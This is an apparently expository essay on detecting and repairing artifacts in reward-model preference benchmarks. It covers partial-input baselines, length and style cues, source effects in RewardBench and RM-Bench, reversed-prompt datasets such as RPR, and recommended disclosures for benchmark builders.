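Researchers can test whether a cue such as headings reflects a real preference by showing raters the prompt and two versions of one response that differ only in that cue. If raters consistently prefer the version with headings, the preference is real. If they split evenly but headings still predict the benchmark's labels, the association probably comes from how the pairs were constructed or from headings accompanying better content. The raters should resemble the original labellers, because a cue that experts ignore might still have influenced crowd workers.

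Lu and colleagues built similar pairs to test reward models. They lengthened responses and then shortened the longer versions, trying to keep the content the same. An ordinary reward model's choices between the two versions split about 25 to 75, compared with about 48 to 52 for a model trained with their decoder. Showing people the same pairs would reveal whether their choices matched the ordinary model's.

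Developers may not want to reward every real preference. If users prefer responses with headings, a benchmark of what users choose should keep that preference as part of the intended signal, even if a baseline can predict it. But a benchmark of factual accuracy should exclude it, because rewarding headings would favor presentation over truth.

### Low scores and two-part rules

A score near 50% shows only that the classifier tested found no usable artifact in the input it was given. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in the inference dataset SNLI. A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A and F meant contradiction, and A and D meant neutral, with similar combinations for the other code words. No single code word identified a label,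 so the codes were useless to a classifier that saw only one of the sentences, but a classifier that saw both could label every item correctly without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier reached 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise, a gain equivalent to solving 15% of the items the hypothesis-only version had missed. Given the noun "camera", for example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. Similar training items paired crying children with premises about children smiling at cameras. The hypothesis-only baseline could not have detected this pattern because it depends on a word in the premise. Feng and colleagues call the noun useless to humans, though a person might reasonably guess that a child posing for a camera isn't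 crying.

Preference pairs can hide an equally simple rule. In a benchmark where half the prompts are questions, the chosen response could be the longer one for every question and the shorter one for every other prompt. Always picking the longer response, or always the shorter, would score 50%. A baseline that sees only the prompt would also score 50%, because the responses come in random order. But a rule that checks for a question mark and then compares lengths would score 100%. The length rule that changed direction between *RewardBench*'s sections was a milder version of this.

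A classifier given the full responses might score above 50%, because answers to questions often look different from other text. If it could correctly identify from the responses 80% of the time whether the prompt was a question, it would pick the chosen response 80% of the time. A low score from a length rule is therefore much weaker evidence than a low score from a well-trained text classifier. Neither score rules out a simple rule that also uses the prompt.

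The two-part rule would also distort the results of some of the other tests. Measured in bits, the prompt would add one full bit per pair beyond what length provides, which is the maximum possible, even though the rule uses almost none of the prompt's content. A reward model that followed the rule would reverse its preference whenever a prompt swap replaced a question with a command, so it would appear to attend to the prompt without understanding the request. One remedy, following Feng and colleagues, is to add simple prompt features to the baseline one at a time, such as a question mark, the number of words or the topic. A sharp rise in the baseline's accuracy would reveal the rule.

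### Models that could ignore the context but don't

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the context when a dataset can be partly solved without it. They used SNLI and a related dataset in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Their RoBERTa classifier scored 70% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise as well. They then took items that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had classified correctly and rewrote the context by hand so that a different label became correct. In one item, they changed the premise from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which changed the label for the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert from contradiction to entailment.

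The RoBERTa model with full input correctly classified about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items (averaged from the published results) and about 76% of the 300 from the other dataset. A word-based model with the same input scored 16% and 24%, so the edits had not just added new giveaway words. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but don't prove that it is.

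Their title somewhat overstates their results. Accuracy was only 42% on the items they changed from neutral to entailment, and they attribute some of the remaining errors to cues in the unchanged sentence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) examined ten datasets across four tasks and found that reliance on partial input varied, mainly with the data. It also found that giving GPT-3 more worked examples raised its accuracy but made it less likely to change its answer when part of the input changed. A model can therefore score higher on a dataset while relying less on the context.

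Even when models use the context, the original benchmark may not show it. Srikanth and Rudinger needed 600 new items to show that models did. Suppose two reward models both score 80% on a set of pairs, one by using the prompt and the other by using only the responses. Even if we know that the first model uses the prompt, the benchmark still can't distinguish the two.

A reward model can beat a response-only baseline without using the prompt. If the baseline scores 65% and the reward model scores 90%, the extra 25 points could come from the prompt or from regularities in the responses that the baseline was too weak to find.

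Srikanth and Rudinger's edits suit preference pairs well. An analyst keeps both responses and changes the prompt so that the rejected response becomes the better one, for instance by adding "in one sentence" to a request whose chosen response is a long explanation. A classifier that doesn't see the prompt picks the same response both times, so it must be wrong once. Edits that only changed the requested length would test just another simple rule, so the edits should also change the subject, the facts and the purpose of the request.

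The table gives the conclusion that each result permits and a tempting one that it doesn't.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| A trained response-only baseline is clearly above 50% on new prompts | Something in the responses predicts the label in this benchmark | That it is an artifact, or that reward models use it |
| The trained baseline succeeds but an untrained judge doesn't | The cue may be specific to this benchmark or its labellers | That ordinary reward models gain from it |
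| Deleting a cue that doesn't affect merit lowers accuracy to about 50% | The baseline relied on an artifact | That a different classifier would find no others |
| Accuracy survives rewording of the cue | The baseline uses what the wording conveys, or another cue | That the pairs are free of artifacts |
| People without the prompt pick the chosen response and identify a real fault | These pairs test visible quality | That they test whether a response fits its prompt |
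| Accuracy falls once the responses stop restating the question | The baseline used the restated question or the facts with it | That no cue from construction remains |
| Raters prefer the cue when the content is equal | People like them really hold this preference | That a reward model ought to share it |
| The baseline is near 50%, with a narrow interval | This classifier found little or nothing in this input | That a stronger one would fail, or that no two-part rule exists |
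| The baseline is near 50%, with a wide interval | The test had too few pairs to decide | That the benchmark is sound |
| A reward model scores far above the baseline | It uses something that the baseline missed | That this is the prompt |
| A reward model reverses its preference when an edited prompt reverses the right answer | It uses the prompt on those pairs | That it understands the request, or that the original benchmark tests this |

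## Tracing a score to how the pairs were made, and repairing them

When a prompt-free baseline beats guessing, the best clues to the reason are usually in how the pairs were made: who or what wrote each response, under which instructions, and who or what decided the label. If this process treats the two responses differently, a classifier can tell them apart by something other than quality.

### What each recipe can leave behind

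The easiest way to get a better and a worse response is to take them from a stronger and a weaker model. Lambert and colleagues did this in three of RewardBench's five Chat subsets, which pair GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B, and Tulu 2 DPO 70B with Davinci-003. These subsets supply 290 of the Chat section's 358 pairs, and in all 290, knowing which model wrote each response is enough to identify the one labeled better.

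*Long-form RewardBench* has a similar, unplanned trace. The paper collected answers from more than 15 models. In four of the five subsets, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. The paper then drew one answer at random as the chosen response, and drew again if fewer than three answers had lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to agree that the chosen response was better than all three rejected ones. A weak model's answer seldom scores higher than three others, so the chosen responses came largely from proprietary models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models.

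The chosen responses are also longer on average in every subset. The difference is 5% in Reasoning, where the labels come from a rule-based check of the solution, and 33% to 55% in the four subsets where they come from language-model judges. The judges may favour length, though detail also matters more in an essay than in a proof.

Another common way to make pairs is to set human text against model text. RewardBench's math pairs set a correct human-written solution against an incorrect one from GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024) notes that the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, and suggests this may partly explain why reward models score above 95% on these pairs. The difference in length would also explain why picking the shorter response works so well on them. In the 5,386 training pairs of *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the accepted response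 91.0% of the time. If models wrote all the rejected responses, a classifier that always recognised human writing and guessed on the remaining pairs would score 95.5%.

Some benchmark builders insert errors instead. RewardBench's code pairs match a correct program with a buggy one, and *RewardBench 2* instructed models to make subtle factual mistakes for part of its Factuality subset. The mistake is a legitimate reason to prefer one response, but a model instructed to make mistakes may also write more vaguely or at greater length. For Factuality, two language models then sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate regardless of the instructions used to generate them, which should weaken any link between these style differences and the labels.

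The Safety subset of *RewardBench 2* compares refusals with compliant responses. For the Focus subset, a language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and answers to the rewritten prompts become the rejected responses. The builders checked this method by hand but did not check every item it produced.

Instructions can make the two responses in a pair detectably different even when one model writes both, as in the personalized pairs of Ma and colleagues. Annotators rated the rejected responses only 1.44 to 1.49 out of 5 for meeting the user's listed wishes. An ordinary answer, written without the list, would probably meet a few of them by chance. The instruction to avoid them may therefore have made the rejected responses odd in other ways too.

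The surface rules that Ravuru and Srivastava found in *RewardBench 2* roughly match how the pairs were made. The rules were common in Focus and Safety, where the chosen and rejected responses differ by design. They were rare or absent in Math and Precise IF, where every response is an ordinary attempt at the prompt, and a majority vote or a checking program then labels it chosen or rejected. The comparison is imperfect because Math and Precise IF are also much smaller, and Ties, which had the most rules, doesn't fit the pattern.

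### From a baseline's success to a suspect

A source classifier can help test whether authorship explains a score. It is trained to predict which model or set of instructions produced a response, without using the preference labels. The analyst then uses the training pairs to calculate how often each source wins, and for each test pair picks the response whose predicted source won more often. If this does about as well as a baseline trained on the labels, authorship could account for that baseline's success. Because better models write better answers, the next step is to rescore the baseline on pairs whose responses share a source, where authorship can't help it choose.

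| What succeeds without the prompt | Recipe to suspect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A length rule, in one direction throughout a subset | Human against model text, or a judge that likes detail | Rescore pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10% |
| A source classifier | Strong against weak model, or human against model | Rescore pairs with one source on both sides |
| Function words, though one model wrote both sides | Different instructions for each side, such as following or avoiding a rubric | Repeat both instructions with an unrelated rubric and see whether the classifier still separates the results |
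| A text classifier on pairs with injected errors | Traces of the editing | Make harmless edits to correct responses and see whether their scores fall |
| Refusal phrases | Refusal against compliance | Count how often the refusal is right in each subset |
| A trained classifier, while an untrained judge scores below 50% | A polished answer to a different prompt | Have one model answer both prompts and rescore |
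| An untrained judge, but no surface-feature baseline | Visible errors, which may be legitimate | Ask people without the prompt to point out the error |

### Repairs that treat both sides alike

Taking both responses from one generator removes authorship as a cue. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared single-generator and mixed-generator pairs as training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each mixed pair set a GPT-4o answer against one from the chatbot itself. For the single-generator pairs, the chatbot wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and the worst. A linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses by a wide margin in the GPT-4o pairs, and the training loss on those pairs fell almost to zero within a few steps. Chatbots trained on the GPT-4o pairs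 were easier to trick into harmful answers than those trained on their own text.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had learned superficial cues. That is plausible, but GPT-4o's answers differ in content as well as style, and a chatbot may learn more from text similar to its own. Using a single generator doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is free of superficial cues, because a reward model that picks the best and worst answers can introduce its own length bias. In Ma and colleagues' pairs, which also have one generator, style alone was enough to score 61% to 65%.

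Matching length and formatting is more direct. Builders should match them within pairs, not just on average, and recount after any later filtering. Matching doesn't touch wording, and it discards pairs in which the extra detail was a real advantage. (Removing items that existing models find easy is a different repair, because it can discard sound pairs and keep flawed ones.)

Paraphrasing can give both responses in a pair the same surface style if the same rewriter handles both. The RewardMATH benchmark used GPT-4 to rewrite only the correct, human-written solutions, then compared each rewrite with nine wrong solutions from models. Most reward models picked the correct solution 30% of the time or less.

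Part of that fall from 95% comes from having ten candidates instead of two. Under the independent normal model used earlier for converting scores, 95% on pairs corresponds to about 77% on ten candidates. The rest could come from losing the human style or from harder wrong solutions. But the right answer is now always GPT-4's rewrite, which a source classifier might learn to recognise.

*DynaCF* (2026) also rewrites only the chosen response, to neutralise its formatting, verbosity and tone, and measures how much the reward gap changes. This works for testing how sensitive a reward model is to style, but benchmark pairs built this way would have the rewriter's habits only in the chosen response.

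### Crossing content with style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) kept the style cues but made them favor the correct response in some comparisons and the incorrect one in others. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. For chat, they used a long prompt full of examples to make it insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled it repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong solution. They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. They compared every correct version with every incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons.

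The results for one reward model, FsfairX, on the chat items are an example. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs in which FsfairX preferred the correct response.

| Correct response | Against concise error | Against detailed error | Against markdown error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

When both responses are concise, FsfairX usually finds the error. If the wrong one is detailed, it almost never does.

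Liu and colleagues call the average of the three cells below the diagonal Easy accuracy, since the correct response there has the more elaborate style. The diagonal gives Normal accuracy, and the three cells above it give Hard accuracy, since the incorrect response there has the more elaborate style. A rule that always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. With half credit for ties on the diagonal, it would average exactly 50%, as would any other rule that used only the style category.

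Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall average (70.1%), scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Nemotron-340B-Reward did better on Hard, at 56.1%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored higher on Hard (69.4%) than on Easy (57.5%), so it apparently favors plainer answers. On Hard pairs alone it would look far better than Skywork, which is a good reason to publish all three figures.

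Crossing balances only the styles that the builders varied. Within the detailed and markdown chat versions, the wrong answers are about 16% longer on average than the right ones, so preferring shorter answers may still help when both answers have the same style.

The safety items have a larger gap in their design. Refusing is right in 284 of them and wrong in 157, so always preferring the refusal would score 64%. Where refusing is right, the harmful answer comes from an uncensored Llama model, and where refusing is wrong, the helpful answer comes from GPT-4o. A classifier that could recognise refusals and tell the two models' answers apart could pick the right response without the prompt. GPT-4o also made the plainer and shorter versions, which probably makes the source models harder to distinguish there.

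More fundamentally, a judge can often find the error without the prompt. In one *RM-Bench* example, the correct response says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. Anyone who knows the physics can choose between them. *RM-Bench* is a good test of whether a reward model puts correctness above style, but it doesn't show that the model uses the prompt.

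### The same two responses under two prompts

The strongest repair gives each pair of responses two prompts that reverse the label. Let there be $N$ response pairs. Response $A_i$ is better under prompt $x_i$, and response $B_i$ is better under prompt $x_i'$. A deterministic rule that sees only the responses must make the same choice both times. Let $c_i$ be 1 if it picks $A_i$, 0 if it picks $B_i$, and one half if it calls a tie. It earns $c_i$ under the first prompt and $1-c_i$ under the second, so

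$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c_i+(1-c_i)\big]=\frac12$$

This holds for both a word count and a language model with perfect knowledge of the world. Counting ties as losses can only lower the result. It also holds for a reward model whose score is one number for the prompt plus another for the response, because the reward gap between two responses is then the same for every prompt.

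As with the training loss, a prompt-free classifier can do no better here than give each response a 50% chance of being correct, so the responses alone provide no usable information. Items with four candidates need four prompts, each making a different candidate correct, and a prompt-free rule then scores 25%.

The proof requires the same rule to judge both items, regardless of the order of the responses. The earlier precautions of scoring an encoder in both orders and keeping both items in the same fold therefore apply. Splitting the items across folds can push accuracy far below 50%, as it did for Kirin's probe.

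A stricter score gives credit only when the model gets both items right. *PairPref* (2026), which tests whether a chatbot applies a remembered preference only where it fits, scores its paired situations this way. A prompt-free rule would score 0% on reversed preference pairs under this method. A reward model with 65% ordinary accuracy might get both items right in as few as 30% of cases.

### Datasets with reversed labels

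*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a dataset, called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each request has two responses and two contexts, and the better response depends on the context. The context is either a short criterion or a scenario describing who is asking and why. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, which has 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. People checked 100 samples with criteria and 100 with scenarios, and agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels, respectively.

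The table compares RPR with Preference Bench, an earlier dataset that also supplies a context. "Without" means that the trained model received the request but not the context, which is part of its prompt.

| Model | RPR without (%) | RPR with criterion (%) | RPR with scenario (%) | Preference Bench without (%) | Preference Bench with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
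| Mistral RM 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Mistral RM 7B, trained on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

Every item in Preference Bench includes a context, but the models do almost as well without it, so adding a context doesn't make it necessary. On RPR, they drop to about chance without the context.

They don't drop to exactly 50%, though, as the proof shows they should if each response pair appears under both contexts. This is most likely because the evaluation used only one context per pair, in which case 52.3% on 1,000 test pairs is within the range expected from chance. But if that context were always the one GPT-4 Turbo had written first, a trained classifier could learn the difference between GPT-4 Turbo's first and second responses. Scoring each pair under both contexts would keep that difference from raising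 accuracy.

Reversal doesn't stop a model from matching words. One RPR request is for a five-paragraph essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion requires "verified nutritional facts and historical data", and the other requires the economic impact on the food industry. The first response uses "nutritional" and "historical", and the second uses "economic", "impact" and "industry". Choosing the response that shares more words with the criterion, ignoring common words, gets both items right. This method doesn't detect that neither response is a five-paragraph essay.

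Models do worse with the longer scenarios, which are less direct than the criteria. The eight models that Pitis and colleagues tested without training on RPR scored about 10 points lower on average (calculated from their results), while human agreement fell by only two points. The larger drop for models is consistent with some reliance on matching words, but scenarios also require more inference, and those for the pizza essay still contain the giveaway words. A baseline that only counts the words each response shares with the prompt would help separate these two explanations.

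There is better evidence that training on RPR teaches more than word matching. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs and added a context asking for bad examples, which should reverse the labels but shares no topic words with either response. On Preference Bench, the Mistral model agreed with the original labels 50.5% of the time, and the version trained on RPR agreed 29.3% of the time. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the figures were 64.8% and 51.8%. The trained version clearly responds to the context, but far from reliably. Mao and colleagues' reversed copies, which lowered accuracy when added to the training data, all depended on a request for length. RPR's contexts are far more varied, which may be why they worked better.

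Multifaceted Bench has a similar structure. Pitis and colleagues paired responses to the same request under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Most models scored 50% to 52% without those instructions and 56% to 79% with them. One model reached 57.3% without them, perhaps because the data was not designed for exact reversal.

Some existing benchmarks would take little work to convert. The rejected responses in Focus answer rewritten prompts that the builders already have. A rejected response should beat the response to the original prompt when both are judged against the rewritten one. However, FLIP does well on Focus by comparing inferred instructions with the real one, so word matching would probably solve many of these pairs.

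Other pairs are hard to convert. A solution that says 36 minus 5 is 30 is wrong under any question, whereas if one solution subtracts 5 lost pencils from 36 and another subtracts 6, changing the number in the question reverses the label. It's also hard to find a harmless prompt that makes a harmful answer the better response, because such an answer fits few requests other than the one that produced it. Reversal excludes every fault that is visible without the prompt, which a reward model should also catch. Reversed pairs therefore belong in a separate section of a benchmark, alongside pairs that test general quality.

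### What a benchmark should publish

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give a useful example of disclosure. They trained reward models to prefer harmful advice, to see how far the preference would spread, so the "chosen" response in most of their data is the harmful one. They generated harmful and sound answers in separate passes, because a model that writes both at once may write them to contrast. They set length and the amount of hedging for each batch independently of the label, and used a different model to write the evaluation pairs. They also published the balance they achieved, and this table shows part of it.

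| Dataset | Pairs | Tokens, chosen | Tokens, rejected | Hedge words, chosen | Hedge words, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, training | 1,000 | 221.4 | 235.1 | 5.76 | 5.85 |
| Financial, training | 1,000 | 201.8 | 222.7 | 4.40 | 4.53 |
| Politeness control, training | 1,000 | 138.5 | 107.2 | 6.05 | 4.43 |
| Evaluation | 799 | 174.3 | 178.9 | 3.40 | 2.63 |

Each control pair contains two sound answers, and the chosen response is the more polite one. Puri and Prakash say that these pairs are not balanced. The chosen responses are 29% longer and have 37% more hedge words. (Their table gives the length difference as 22.6% because it divides by the larger average.) The chosen response has an exclamation mark in 41% of the pairs, and the rejected response never has one. A rule that picked the response with the exclamation mark, and guessed when neither had one, would be right 70.5%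 of the time. An exclamation mark may be part of sounding friendly, so this difference isn't necessarily an artifact.

The disclosure also helps to interpret their results. After training on the control pairs, a reward model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the evaluation pairs, up from none. Its preferences also became more closely related to hedging, and the harmful evaluation answers contain more hedge words. Because Puri and Prakash had counted hedge words, they could offer hedging as a possible explanation.

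Averages alone are not enough, and a builder who already has the pairs can add the rest at little cost. A reward model benchmark should publish, for each subset:

- the source of every response, including the model, its instructions and any later rewriting, and who or what decided the label;
- the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, shorter or equal in length, recounted after the last filter;
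- a table of surface features for both sides, with the share of pairs in which only one response has each feature;
- the accuracy of a length rule, a surface-feature baseline and a response-only baseline, with intervals, the treatment of ties, and a statement of whether each one learned from the benchmark's own labels;
- the accuracy of a source classifier, and of the response-only baseline on pairs with one source;
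- each baseline's prediction for every pair, so that others can check whether reward models fail on the same ones;
- where the task allows it, results on reversed prompts, with the share of response pairs that a model gets right under both and the score of a word-overlap baseline.
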